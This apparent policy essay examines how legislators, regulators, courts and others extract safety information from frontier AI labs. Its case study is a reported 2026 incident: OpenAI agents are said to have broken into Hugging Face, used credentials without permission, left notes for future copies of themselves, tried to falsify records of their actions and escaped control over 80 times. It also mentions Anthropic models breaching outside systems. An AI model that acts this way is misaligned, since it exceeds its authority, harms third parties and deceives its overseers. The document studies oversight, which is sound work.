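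After the subpoenas, Meta said it had delivered more than 50,000 pages by July, but Jordan maintained that it was withholding the internal messages he most wanted. He scheduled a committee vote on holding Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in contempt. Meta then produced internal emails about pressure from the White House, and Jordan called off the vote and began publishing extracts.

Jordan had asked the same companies about the same subject with and without subpoena power, and the emails came only after he could issue subpoenas and had threatened to enforce them. They also took seven months to arrive. The public saw only the emails that Jordan selected, which is a limitation when the chair has a political case to make.

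### Section 6(b) orders

The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer without first asking them to do so voluntarily. On September 11, 2025, it sent Section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The commission asked how the companies tested for harm to children before and after release, how they made money from engagement, and what they did with personal information from conversations.

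One of those questions closely resembles one that Senator Markey asked Meta about whether it had researched the effects of chatbots on younger users. Meta did not answer it in its 2023 reply, and Markey could only complain that the company had ignored him. Meta has a legal duty to answer the commission, however, and the commission can ask a court to enforce the order.

The answers go to the commission's staff, and the public learns about them only if the commission publishes a report, which by law must leave out trade secrets and confidential business information. In January 2024 the commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe the partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. In a report published about 12 months later, staff wrote that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services and that some partners gained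 access to sensitive technical information. Staff described some terms without identifying which company had agreed to them.

A 2020 study of social media and video companies took almost four years to reach the public. If the chatbot study's timing falls between these two, its report would come out between late 2026 and mid-2029. That is too slow for questions about a model that a lab will replace within months, but fast enough for matters that change more slowly, such as contracts, testing budgets and how a company treats children.

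The FTC sent its orders to nine companies in 2020, five in 2024 and seven in 2025. The commission doesn't need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act when it sends orders to fewer than ten companies, which is probably why none of these studies covered a whole industry.

### State subpoenas

State attorneys general have moved faster than the federal government. In December 2025 a coalition of 42 states sent a warning letter to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI about protecting vulnerable chatbot users. Six months later the same coalition subpoenaed OpenAI, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The states wanted records on advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, health data, and sycophancy (chatbots telling users what they want to hear).

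OpenAI's statement that it would engage "constructively" was generic, and reporters learned little more. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) described a subpoena from "several states" and reported that the Associated Press had emailed a dozen attorneys general for details without getting a response. Such silence is normal during an investigation, so a state subpoena can succeed for months without anyone outside knowing.

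Florida moved to legal action more directly. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a subpoena to OpenAI over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The state sued in early June and named Sam Altman personally in the complaint. OpenAI said that it had cooperated with law enforcement and that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support.

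The subpoenas about the Hugging Face break-in grew out of the preservation letter of August 3. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, presented the letter as a demand for transparency, although it mainly told OpenAI to keep records. Alabama, one of the 15 signatories, then asked for the records themselves in a subpoena that its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced on August 24.

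*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, contains 16 requests. (A subpoena duces tecum demands documents.) Several overlap with Casar's letter two weeks earlier. In the eighth, the office asks OpenAI to identify everyone at the company who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, and in the ninth it asks for the related documents. Casar's group had asked OpenAI a similar question, which the company skipped. Other requests are for everything on earlier incidents in which an OpenAI model used someone else's credentials or entered a system without permission.

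Alabama's instructions rule out many of the ways companies avoid answering letters. OpenAI must match each document to a numbered request and state in writing when it has none that fit. If it withholds a document as privileged, it must list the author, the recipients, the date and the legal basis. Someone at the company must sign an affidavit of compliance. The definitions also specify the version of one OpenAI blog post that was online on August 6, which prevents confusion if the company edits it. A legislator could copy most of these rules into a letter but couldn't enforce any of them.

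The requests are less careful. Several demand "all Documents" relating to a subject, with no limit on dates, and the July break-in alone involved hundreds of agents that each left records. OpenAI's lawyers would probably object to the burden, as Halliburton's did, and negotiate for months. Alabama also never asks how many incidents there were, so OpenAI could satisfy the requests about other incidents by handing over a mass of files and leaving the state to count. One written question asking for the number of incidents by month would have been harder to delay.

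Alabama does not seem to have announced what it received.

### California and the figure of 80

California has published more about its subpoenas than any other state, though it has given only its own account. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report based on the complaint. Bonta sued the company in San Francisco 47 days later, on November 16.

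California alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI recently admitted to Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents "over 80 times during testing". Casar's group had asked how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorized limits, and Senator Blumenthal had asked for a list of incidents. OpenAI's August reply to Casar disclosed nothing comparable. The complaint made a figure public 98 days after Casar's letter.

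The next paragraph of the complaint suggests that a subpoena does not guarantee disclosure. In it, the state alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says the subpoenas had so far produced a little material that was already public, blog posts it calls "self-serving", and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents in general terms.

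Judged by the same standard as a reply to a letter, this disclosure contains one new specific fact, a partial answer and many pointers to other material. OpenAI allegedly answered a legal demand much as it had answered Casar's voluntary request, by sending what was already published. The messages to outsiders are probably the most valuable documents. If they include notices to organizations affected by the agents, they could lead investigators to witnesses outside the company.

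These are all allegations, which the state makes "based on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not proved them. Even before trial, some are more credible than others. Bonta's office knows firsthand what OpenAI told it and which documents arrived, so it is unlikely to be wrong that the figure exists. It has much weaker grounds for its claims about OpenAI's internal culture, which it blames for the attack. "Lost control" may also be the state's description of events that OpenAI would describe more mildly.

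The reported number of incidents varies. The complaint gives "over 80", Headwaters Wire quotes the state's press release as giving "at least 80", and the headline of Mills (2026), *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, gives 81, perhaps inferred from "over 80". Mills also writes that OpenAI never publicly disclosed these incidents. That can't be true of all of them if they include the Hugging Face break-in, as the article also reports.

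According to Mills, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that California seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major labs have found. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic has reported its own incidents and no state has sued it on the same theory. The same day, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during tests before release. In September, it had also proposed national and international systems for reporting incidents. In the remarks Mills quotes, OpenAI does not dispute the figure or answer the charge that it obstructed the investigation.

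Subpoena power may not be why a state got the number that 29 members of Congress couldn't get. The simplest other explanation is timing. OpenAI was still investigating when Casar wrote in August, and an accurate count may not have existed. Anthropic's count changed from three to four within weeks. By November OpenAI had had three more months to search its records, and it might have given Casar the same number if he had asked again.

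The questions also differed. Casar's question covered even a model that obtained a credential or disabled monitoring. California's count of lost control during testing may be much narrower, and the complaint's opening pages don't define the term. If the count is narrower, it wouldn't fully answer Casar's question.

It isn't clear that the subpoenas produced the figure. The state alleges that OpenAI "admitted" it to the Attorney General's Office, and the figure does not appear in the list of what the subpoenas produced. OpenAI may have given it in a written response, or its lawyers may have offered it in a meeting, hoping to avoid a lawsuit. If the lawyers offered it, the best fact in the complaint came from an informal answer given under threat, much like the eight fracking companies' answers to EPA.

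California also had unusual leverage over OpenAI. After signing a memorandum of understanding with Bonta in October 2025, the company could complete the restructuring that made its for-profit business a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public mission alongside profit. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, which harshly criticizes the memorandum, acknowledges that OpenAI met one of the agreement's conditions ahead of the deadline by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board in September 2026. A company that needs a state's continued goodwill has more reason to talk to that state's officials than to a House member in the minority.

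Casar published OpenAI's reply, whereas a state normally keeps an investigation confidential. OpenAI may have been more willing to give a damaging number to an office that seemed likely to keep it private. If so, Bonta's decision to publish the number could make the next company more guarded.

The comparison supports a smaller claim. OpenAI would not give Congress a figure but gave one to an official who could sue, and even that official couldn't get the details in 47 days. That is a short time for a large set of documents, as Jordan's five-month struggle with Meta suggests, and OpenAI might argue that it was still working through the request.

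The penalties alone probably won't deter OpenAI. California's Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers misled, which could make the total far larger. Bonta is also seeking a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models.

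The lawsuit matters for disclosure mostly because it gives the state a new way to seek information. Bonta could have asked a judge only to enforce the subpoenas, but a lawsuit lets the state question OpenAI's employees under oath and demand documents under a judge's supervision.

### Court discovery

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. A company that stalls has to explain itself to a judge, who can order it to comply and punish it if it doesn't. Private parties can use discovery too, and their lawsuits have produced some of the most revealing information about frontier labs.

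Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival lab, sued the company in federal court in August 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Lawyers in the case questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, under oath in October 2025, and the transcript became public the next month. Sutskever testified that, before the board briefly fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. OpenAI had never given the public such a specific account of why its directors lost confidence in Altman.

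The trial in spring 2026 made more evidence public. In May a coalition of over 50 groups wrote to Bonta that the new evidence justified reopening California's agreement with the company, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition had already opposed the agreement, so its reading of the evidence is not neutral. But its letter shows that documents from a dispute between two billionaires can reach a regulator without a request.

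Discovery also produced documents on the subject Markey had asked Meta about. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on its apps. In January 2026 the state released internal messages from early 2024 in which Meta's child-safety staff objected to chatbots that could engage in romantic role-play. Staff wrote these messages a few months after Meta answered Markey's question about young users with a list of safeguards. Reuters reported that other documents portrayed Zuckerberg as resisting parental controls on the chatbots. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to mislead.

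That took just over two years. Discovery is slow and covers only matters relevant to the lawsuit, so Musk's lawyers had little reason to ask about containment tests. Judges commonly let companies keep sensitive documents under seal. A settlement usually ends discovery, and the rest of the files stay private.

More disclosure is likely to come from a group of consolidated lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users. The plaintiffs will probably seek OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and its records of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, according to an article in the National Law Review. A frontier regulator would want similar documents. A legislator can't join such a case but can follow the docket and ask the company for any document a judge has unsealed, since the company will have lost most of its reasons for refusing.

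### Stock-market filings

Companies that sell shares to the public must report significant facts to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors can sue them if the reports are misleading. Because this legal duty exists to protect investors, it leads to disclosure of safety information only when that information affects the share price.

Since December 2023, a listed company has had to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Microsoft, one of the first large companies to use the new reporting form, disclosed on January 19, 2024, that hackers linked to a foreign government had been reading some employees' email, including that of senior executives. It had detected the attack on January 12. In March it added that the attackers had also reached source code and internal systems. Microsoft said the hackers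 had entered a very small percentage of accounts but did not give a number.

A week is much faster than any letter, inquiry or subpoena described here. But the rule would probably have done little about the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was a private company in July 2026. The rule also defines an incident by the danger to the reporting company's own systems or information, so a lab whose agents break into someone else's network may have nothing to report. If OpenAI had been listed and had judged the event material, it might have had to report that agents gained administrator access to its own infrastructure.

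A public company's filings can also reveal information about a private lab it has invested in. In October 2025, Microsoft reported that its stake in OpenAI had cut its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion. Analysts calculated from this that OpenAI had lost around $12 billion in three months, a figure OpenAI had not published.

More AI labs are becoming subject to these duties. SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok chatbot, listed its shares in June 2026, and OpenAI had filed confidentially for its own offering days earlier. Outsiders can't see a confidential filing at first, but the company has to publish it at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. The published filing has to describe major legal risks, which would normally include a 42-state subpoena. Officials preparing questions for a lab should read the risk section first, because the company's lawyers write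 it knowing that investors can sue over an omission.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, the internal Meta document that Markey later requested by name. Staff from Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved the document, which was more than 200 pages long. Its examples of acceptable behavior included "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

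No official had forced this disclosure. Senator Markey had written to Meta in September 2023. The leaked rules were better evidence than a reply to him would have been, because Meta had written them for its own staff.

The leak also prompted officials to act. Hawley opened an inquiry into Meta the next day. On August 25, a group of attorneys general warned Meta, OpenAI and other companies that they would be held accountable for harm to children, and wrote that Meta's reported conduct appeared to break their states' criminal laws (Associated Press, *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*). Markey wrote again in September, and the FTC issued its orders on September 11, four weeks after the Reuters story, though the commission may already have been planning its study. Any research of the kind Markey had originally asked about remained hidden, since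 rules for a chatbot don't show whether anyone studied its effects.

Leaks can also change companies' conduct quickly. In May 2024 the news site Vox published details of exit agreements under which departing OpenAI employees could lose their equity if they criticized the company. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from those terms unless the promise not to criticize was mutual. When five senators asked about the agreements two months later, OpenAI gave them nearly the same commitment, with the same exception. The senators' letter put the commitment on the congressional record, but OpenAI had already made it in response to the leak.

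Investigators also build on what sources tell reporters. On July 24, 2026, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the Hugging Face attack, that an OpenAI agent had left notes for future versions of itself. Ten days later, the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve those notes. Alabama then quoted the wording in its thirteenth request and cited the Reuters article in a footnote. Without the sources, the states might not have known the notes existed.

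Leaks depend on people who may lose their jobs for them. Three OpenAI safety researchers had already been fired when House Democrats wrote about them in October. Leaks are also incomplete and chosen by someone with a point of view, so a company can truthfully object that a document was a draft or lacks context. Even so, once its document leaked, Meta could hardly have claimed that it didn't exist. An official who receives a leaked document should ask the company for the final version and the date it took effect.

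### Disclosure by a victim

Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in on July 16, before OpenAI acknowledged any part in it. It said an autonomous agent had reached internal datasets and credentials, according to Benzinga's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI Over ‘Rogue AI’ Hack* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that its models were responsible.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. Stanciuc, drawing on OpenAI's August report, writes that OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on July 19 and connected it to the break-in on July 20. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have become aware only after Hugging Face informed it. These accounts may describe different moments, since staff could have noticed the activity before realizing that the company's own agents caused it. In both accounts, though, OpenAI understood what had happened only after its agents had left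 Hugging Face's systems and, by OpenAI's own dates, after Hugging Face's public notice.

Informal requests and subpoenas can extract only what a company knows or has in its files. If a letter sent on July 15 had asked OpenAI whether its agents had attacked anyone, the company might therefore have sincerely answered "no". Victims can report attacks that the lab has not noticed.

Hugging Face later published a technical timeline of the attack, which Alabama used to define the events covered by its subpoena. OpenAI had no control over what the timeline contained, and investigators could compare it with OpenAI's account.

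Few victims will be as helpful as Hugging Face, a technology company with the staff to trace an intrusion and a business built on openness. According to the California complaint, OpenAI's agents also got into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, and a government in that position may prefer to say nothing. The organizations that Anthropic's models broke into asked Anthropic not to name them. Other victims won't notice the intrusion. If OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, most of the affected parties have not come forward publicly, although some of those incidents may have harmed no one outside the company.

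An official who gets a poor answer from a lab can still write to the organizations its models are known to have reached. These organizations have their own logs and usually have less to hide. They can also say when someone first told them, which is the point labs find easiest to be vague about.

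## Overseeing a frontier lab without a legal duty to report

Frontier labs do have some legal duties to report, but most of the officials who write to them don't receive those reports. An official should first find out what a lab has already had to document for another government, then ask for a copy.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency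 Services (Cal OES), which also responds to wildfires and earthquakes. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, they must send the office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Catastrophic risk here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The reporting requirement is loosely worded, because a lab that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize.

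New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law on safety frameworks and incident reports.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and any other information it needs to check that developers of general-purpose models comply. It has to state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn the company about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't good enough, the Commission can test the model. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents, and a code of practice that most leading labs signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

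| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Cal OES | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| AI Act (EU) | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

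For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion. The Commission doesn't have to announce its requests for information, so outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it has sent one. As far as is known, California hasn't publicized any penalty under SB 53 either.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban applies no matter who asked the question, so it also helps people outside California. A large lab that lies about such a risk to an individual member of Congress may owe California a penalty, even though the federal false statements law probably doesn't cover the lab's reply. Only California's attorney general can bring the case, so the member would have to send the reply to that office.

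### Why the July break-in fell outside California's law

SB 53 does not seem to have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the July incidents fell outside the law's disclosure rules and that OpenAI had disclosed them voluntarily. OpenAI may have told Cal OES anyway, but the law keeps such reports confidential.

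The gap comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. That provision comes closer to applying, since OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their own actions. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk," and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

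A broader definition might have mattered most before July. OpenAI's agents first breached its internet boundary on May 26, and staff saw an unauthorized message board around then. If the law had covered loss of control without injury, and staff had recognized what they were seeing, a report would have been due by about June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The second condition is important because the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer discovers an incident.

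*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) traces the gap to a compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the incident. He is defending his own work, but the bill's text supports his claim. SB 1047 covered autonomous model behavior that no user had requested if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

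### xAI's challenge to compelled disclosure

xAI is testing in court how much a state can make a lab disclose. It sued over a different California law, AB 2013, which requires generative AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. In its complaint, filed three days before the law took effect in January 2026, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

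On March 4 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win on free speech or any other ground (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The ruling concerned early evidence, and xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, says that an opinion was expected by the end of 2026 and that Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply. Their efforts make it harder for xAI to argue that no lab could publish such a summary safely.

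Two older rulings suggest limits on what disclosure laws can require. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for revealing trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential, but not for revealing data the company submitted knowing that the government might disclose it. A duty to report privately to a regulator, as under SB 53, is therefore easier to defend than a duty to publish. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. The court treated those reports as opinions on contested subjects.

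A list of datasets, a count of incidents and the date of an alert are mostly fact. A summary of how catastrophic a lab thinks its own model could be is closer to opinion, and a lab that wanted to fight SB 53 would probably challenge that disclosure first. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a court brief from a free-speech organization, nevertheless defends transparency laws, arguing that large AI developers act as gatekeepers of information the public needs.

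None of this limits what an official may ask a company to disclose voluntarily. It does give officials another reason to ask for facts, since a legislature could later require companies to answer those questions with less risk of losing in court.

### Ask the same questions every quarter

A congressional office in the minority, a legislature in a state without a frontier AI law or a foreign safety institute may have none of these powers. Such a body can still run a regular program of requests. The first step is a short questionnaire that goes to every frontier lab on the same day each quarter:

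An informal information request could ask a frontier lab how many times in a given quarter its models went beyond their authorized limits during training, testing or internal use, broken down by month and including any use of credentials or systems they had no permission to use. For the three most serious cases, it could ask for the dates of the first automated alert, the first review by an employee and the first notice to anyone affected. It could also ask how many times a model disabled monitoring or altered records of its own actions, and what share of internal agent activity the lab's automated monitoring covered on the last day of the quarter. It could request the date each new model entered internal use and the date of its first completed risk assessment. Other questions could cover each government body to which the lab sent an incident report or risk summary under a legal duty, with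 the date and the law, and each published safety commitment the lab changed, with the old and new wording. The last question could ask for anything important about these subjects that the request left out.

Sending labs the same questionnaire every quarter shows trends that a single letter can't. It also gives labs a reason to start keeping the figures, because they know they will be asked again in three months. The first time, a lab can reasonably answer that it is still counting, but not by the third quarter.

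Raw counts can make a careful lab look worse than a careless one, though, because a lab that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that barely looks. Question 4 lets readers compare each count with the monitoring behind it. Companies may also settle on bland wording and repeat it every quarter. Changing one question each time and keeping the rest would make that harder.

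The workload is modest. Five labs answering eight questions four times a year produce 160 answers. If two people each spend 15 minutes scoring every answer, their combined time is about 80 hours a year. A federal agency could use the questionnaire as the standard form it clears in advance under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

### Write again when something happens

Some events should prompt a new letter before the next quarter, such as a victim or researcher reporting an intrusion, or a lab rating a new model as more dangerous than its earlier ones, weakening its safety framework, or dismissing senior safety staff. The sender should publish the list of these events in advance so that a company can't call a new letter political harassment.

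The sender can use the letter to ask the company to keep its records and give the date of each stage of its discovery. A company that answers early commits to a timeline before its lawyers have settled on an account of events. Early answers can be wrong, as Anthropic's first count was, so the sender should invite a provisional answer and ask when the final one will come.

This step depends on someone outside the lab noticing the event. If agents get past a lab's controls and no victim complains, nothing prompts a letter, and only the answer to the quarterly question about counts might reveal what happened.

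### Publish the questions, the replies and the scores

On a fixed date after each deadline, the sender should publish the questionnaire, every reply in full, the score for each question and any objection from the company. The date should not depend on who has replied, so that a lab that has not replied appears as an empty column next to its competitors. Labs can send sensitive details in a confidential annex, and the public page should list the subject of each annex.

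Labs that care about their reputation with customers, staff or investors have something to lose from a poor score. Others don't seem to mind, like the six companies that still had no safety framework long after the Seoul deadline. If every lab declined the questionnaire, there would be nothing to compare, though the sender could still show the refusals to a committee chair. Scores from a partisan office will persuade fewer people, so a body with members from both parties, or a university under contract, should do the scoring.

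### Compare the answers with reports to other governments

Question 6 makes this step possible. A lab that has filed a report with California or EU authorities can usually say so without revealing the contents. The sender can then ask for a copy, or for a summary without the technical details.

From January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If that report lists five incidents and the labs have admitted to only three in their answers, either a lab has left something out or a smaller developer filed the other two. A follow-up letter to each lab should settle which. Cal OES and the state attorney general may also pass incident reports to the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security, so a federal agency with no AI powers of its own could ask them for those reports.

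Members of the public, as well as developers, can report incidents under SB 53, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. A congressional office that learns of an incident from a victim could file its own report and ask the lab whether it had also filed one.

California's definition of an incident requires an injury, so the first Cal OES report might show no incidents in a year when labs repeatedly lost control of agents. That wouldn't mean that a lab's count of 80 was wrong.

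### Bring in independent reviewers on better terms

Letting outsiders read a lab's records is more useful than sending it another letter, and the August 2026 review of the Hugging Face break-in shows what a lab will currently agree to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

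OpenAI chose the period under review, which left out the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the breaches in May. The parties agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked for one of them, which was whether the design of the test contributed to the behavior. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned fixes would help, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

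OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to describe the scope and terms, and it stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the published version to 30.

The reviewers could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. To check what they received, they picked 100 agent messages at random and tried to find the action behind each one in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. Any reviewer who depends on a company's selection of records should do a similar check.

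METR disclosed other limits. Three people spent six days reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admitted that its worry about discouraging other labs from inviting reviewers had affected its judgment during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

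A reviewer who needs to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, however honest it is. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. The board can issue subpoenas, and it writes its own findings even though airlines and manufacturers help with the investigation. METR's idea of a full investigation is also much larger than what it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to trace bad behavior back to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

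A body without legal powers can't require outside review, but it can ask every lab to agree to review terms before the next incident, when refusing looks worse than it does in a crisis. The reviewers would choose the dates and questions. The company could redact information only for agreed reasons, and the reviewers could publish a list of what they requested but didn't receive. The requesting body would receive the unredacted version in confidence. A lab may still refuse, or choose a reviewer likely to be sympathetic.

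### Give employees a safe way to talk

Employees know which documents exist and which questions a company is avoiding, so a congressional office should publish an encrypted contact for them. It should also name the one or two people who read the messages and keep sources' names out of its ordinary files. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds trains members' staff to do this.

The law protects these sources only in some cases. A 2016 federal statute shields people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a frightening test result that broke no law may not qualify. SB 53 helps because a lab that ignores its own published framework is violating California law, and an employee can often describe a safety concern in those terms. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion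 of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for the law's protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem by chance may not be protected.

A careless follow-up can expose the source. If only six people have seen a memo and the office sends a letter asking for it by title, the company can narrow its search to those six. The office can reduce this risk by adding a broader question about that kind of memo to its quarterly questionnaire and sending it to every lab at once.

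### Put reporting terms in government contracts

Governments buy a lot of AI, and a buyer can require information that a regulator can't. The US Defense Department already makes many of its contractors report cyber incidents affecting sensitive defense information within 72 hours. A similar clause for AI could require a lab to report, within 72 hours, any incident in which a model of the kind it is selling exceeded its authorized limits, including during the lab's own tests. This is the only step here that creates an enforceable duty, because the buyer could withhold payment or end the contract if the lab failed to report.

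The force of a disclosure clause in a government contract depends on how much the lab wants the sale. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and a lab with billions in revenue can afford to lose one. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses also showed how quickly a buyer can turn contract terms into a punishment. A clause should therefore cover the models and risks involved in the purchase and apply to every bidder. Smaller buyers such as cities and universities could adopt the same wording, though a single city would have little influence.

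### Whether voluntary oversight is enough

The Trump administration's best recent evidence that flexible arrangements move quickly is its deadline for hiring external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire them by December 31, 2026. That is three months after the companies promised independent audits. But an auditor hired by a lab normally reports to the lab, and the government will learn only what the terms of the engagement allow. The next administration could also drop the requirement without a vote.

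Supporters of a reporting law argue that governments don't yet know enough to regulate well. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad and late rules may be useless. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime, because companies design their own safeguards and the government checks them. It also accepts that California still has to strengthen the checking and ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues know the law well, though some have since taken jobs close to it, including one at Anthropic and another at Cal OES. One of the report's advisers is at OpenAI.

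Others support federal reporting rules but worry about losing state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from earlier in 2026, the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would have overridden so many state laws.

People who want a licensing regulator think that information alone comes too late. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July version of the main House bill let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. The most persuasive argument for licensing as an oversight tool is that a company that doesn't answer the government's questions can't release its model, whereas under a reporting law the government has to discover that the company left something out. The best argument against it is that a licensing law without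 published standards could lead to more orders like the one against Anthropic in June 2026.

The positions overlap more than their supporters admit. A regulator that can't interpret a lab's reports won't make good licensing decisions, and voluntary testing at CAISI has built some of the expertise that either kind of law would need.

### What the bills in Congress would compel

Three broad bills were under consideration in early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

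| Bill | Status | What a lab would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
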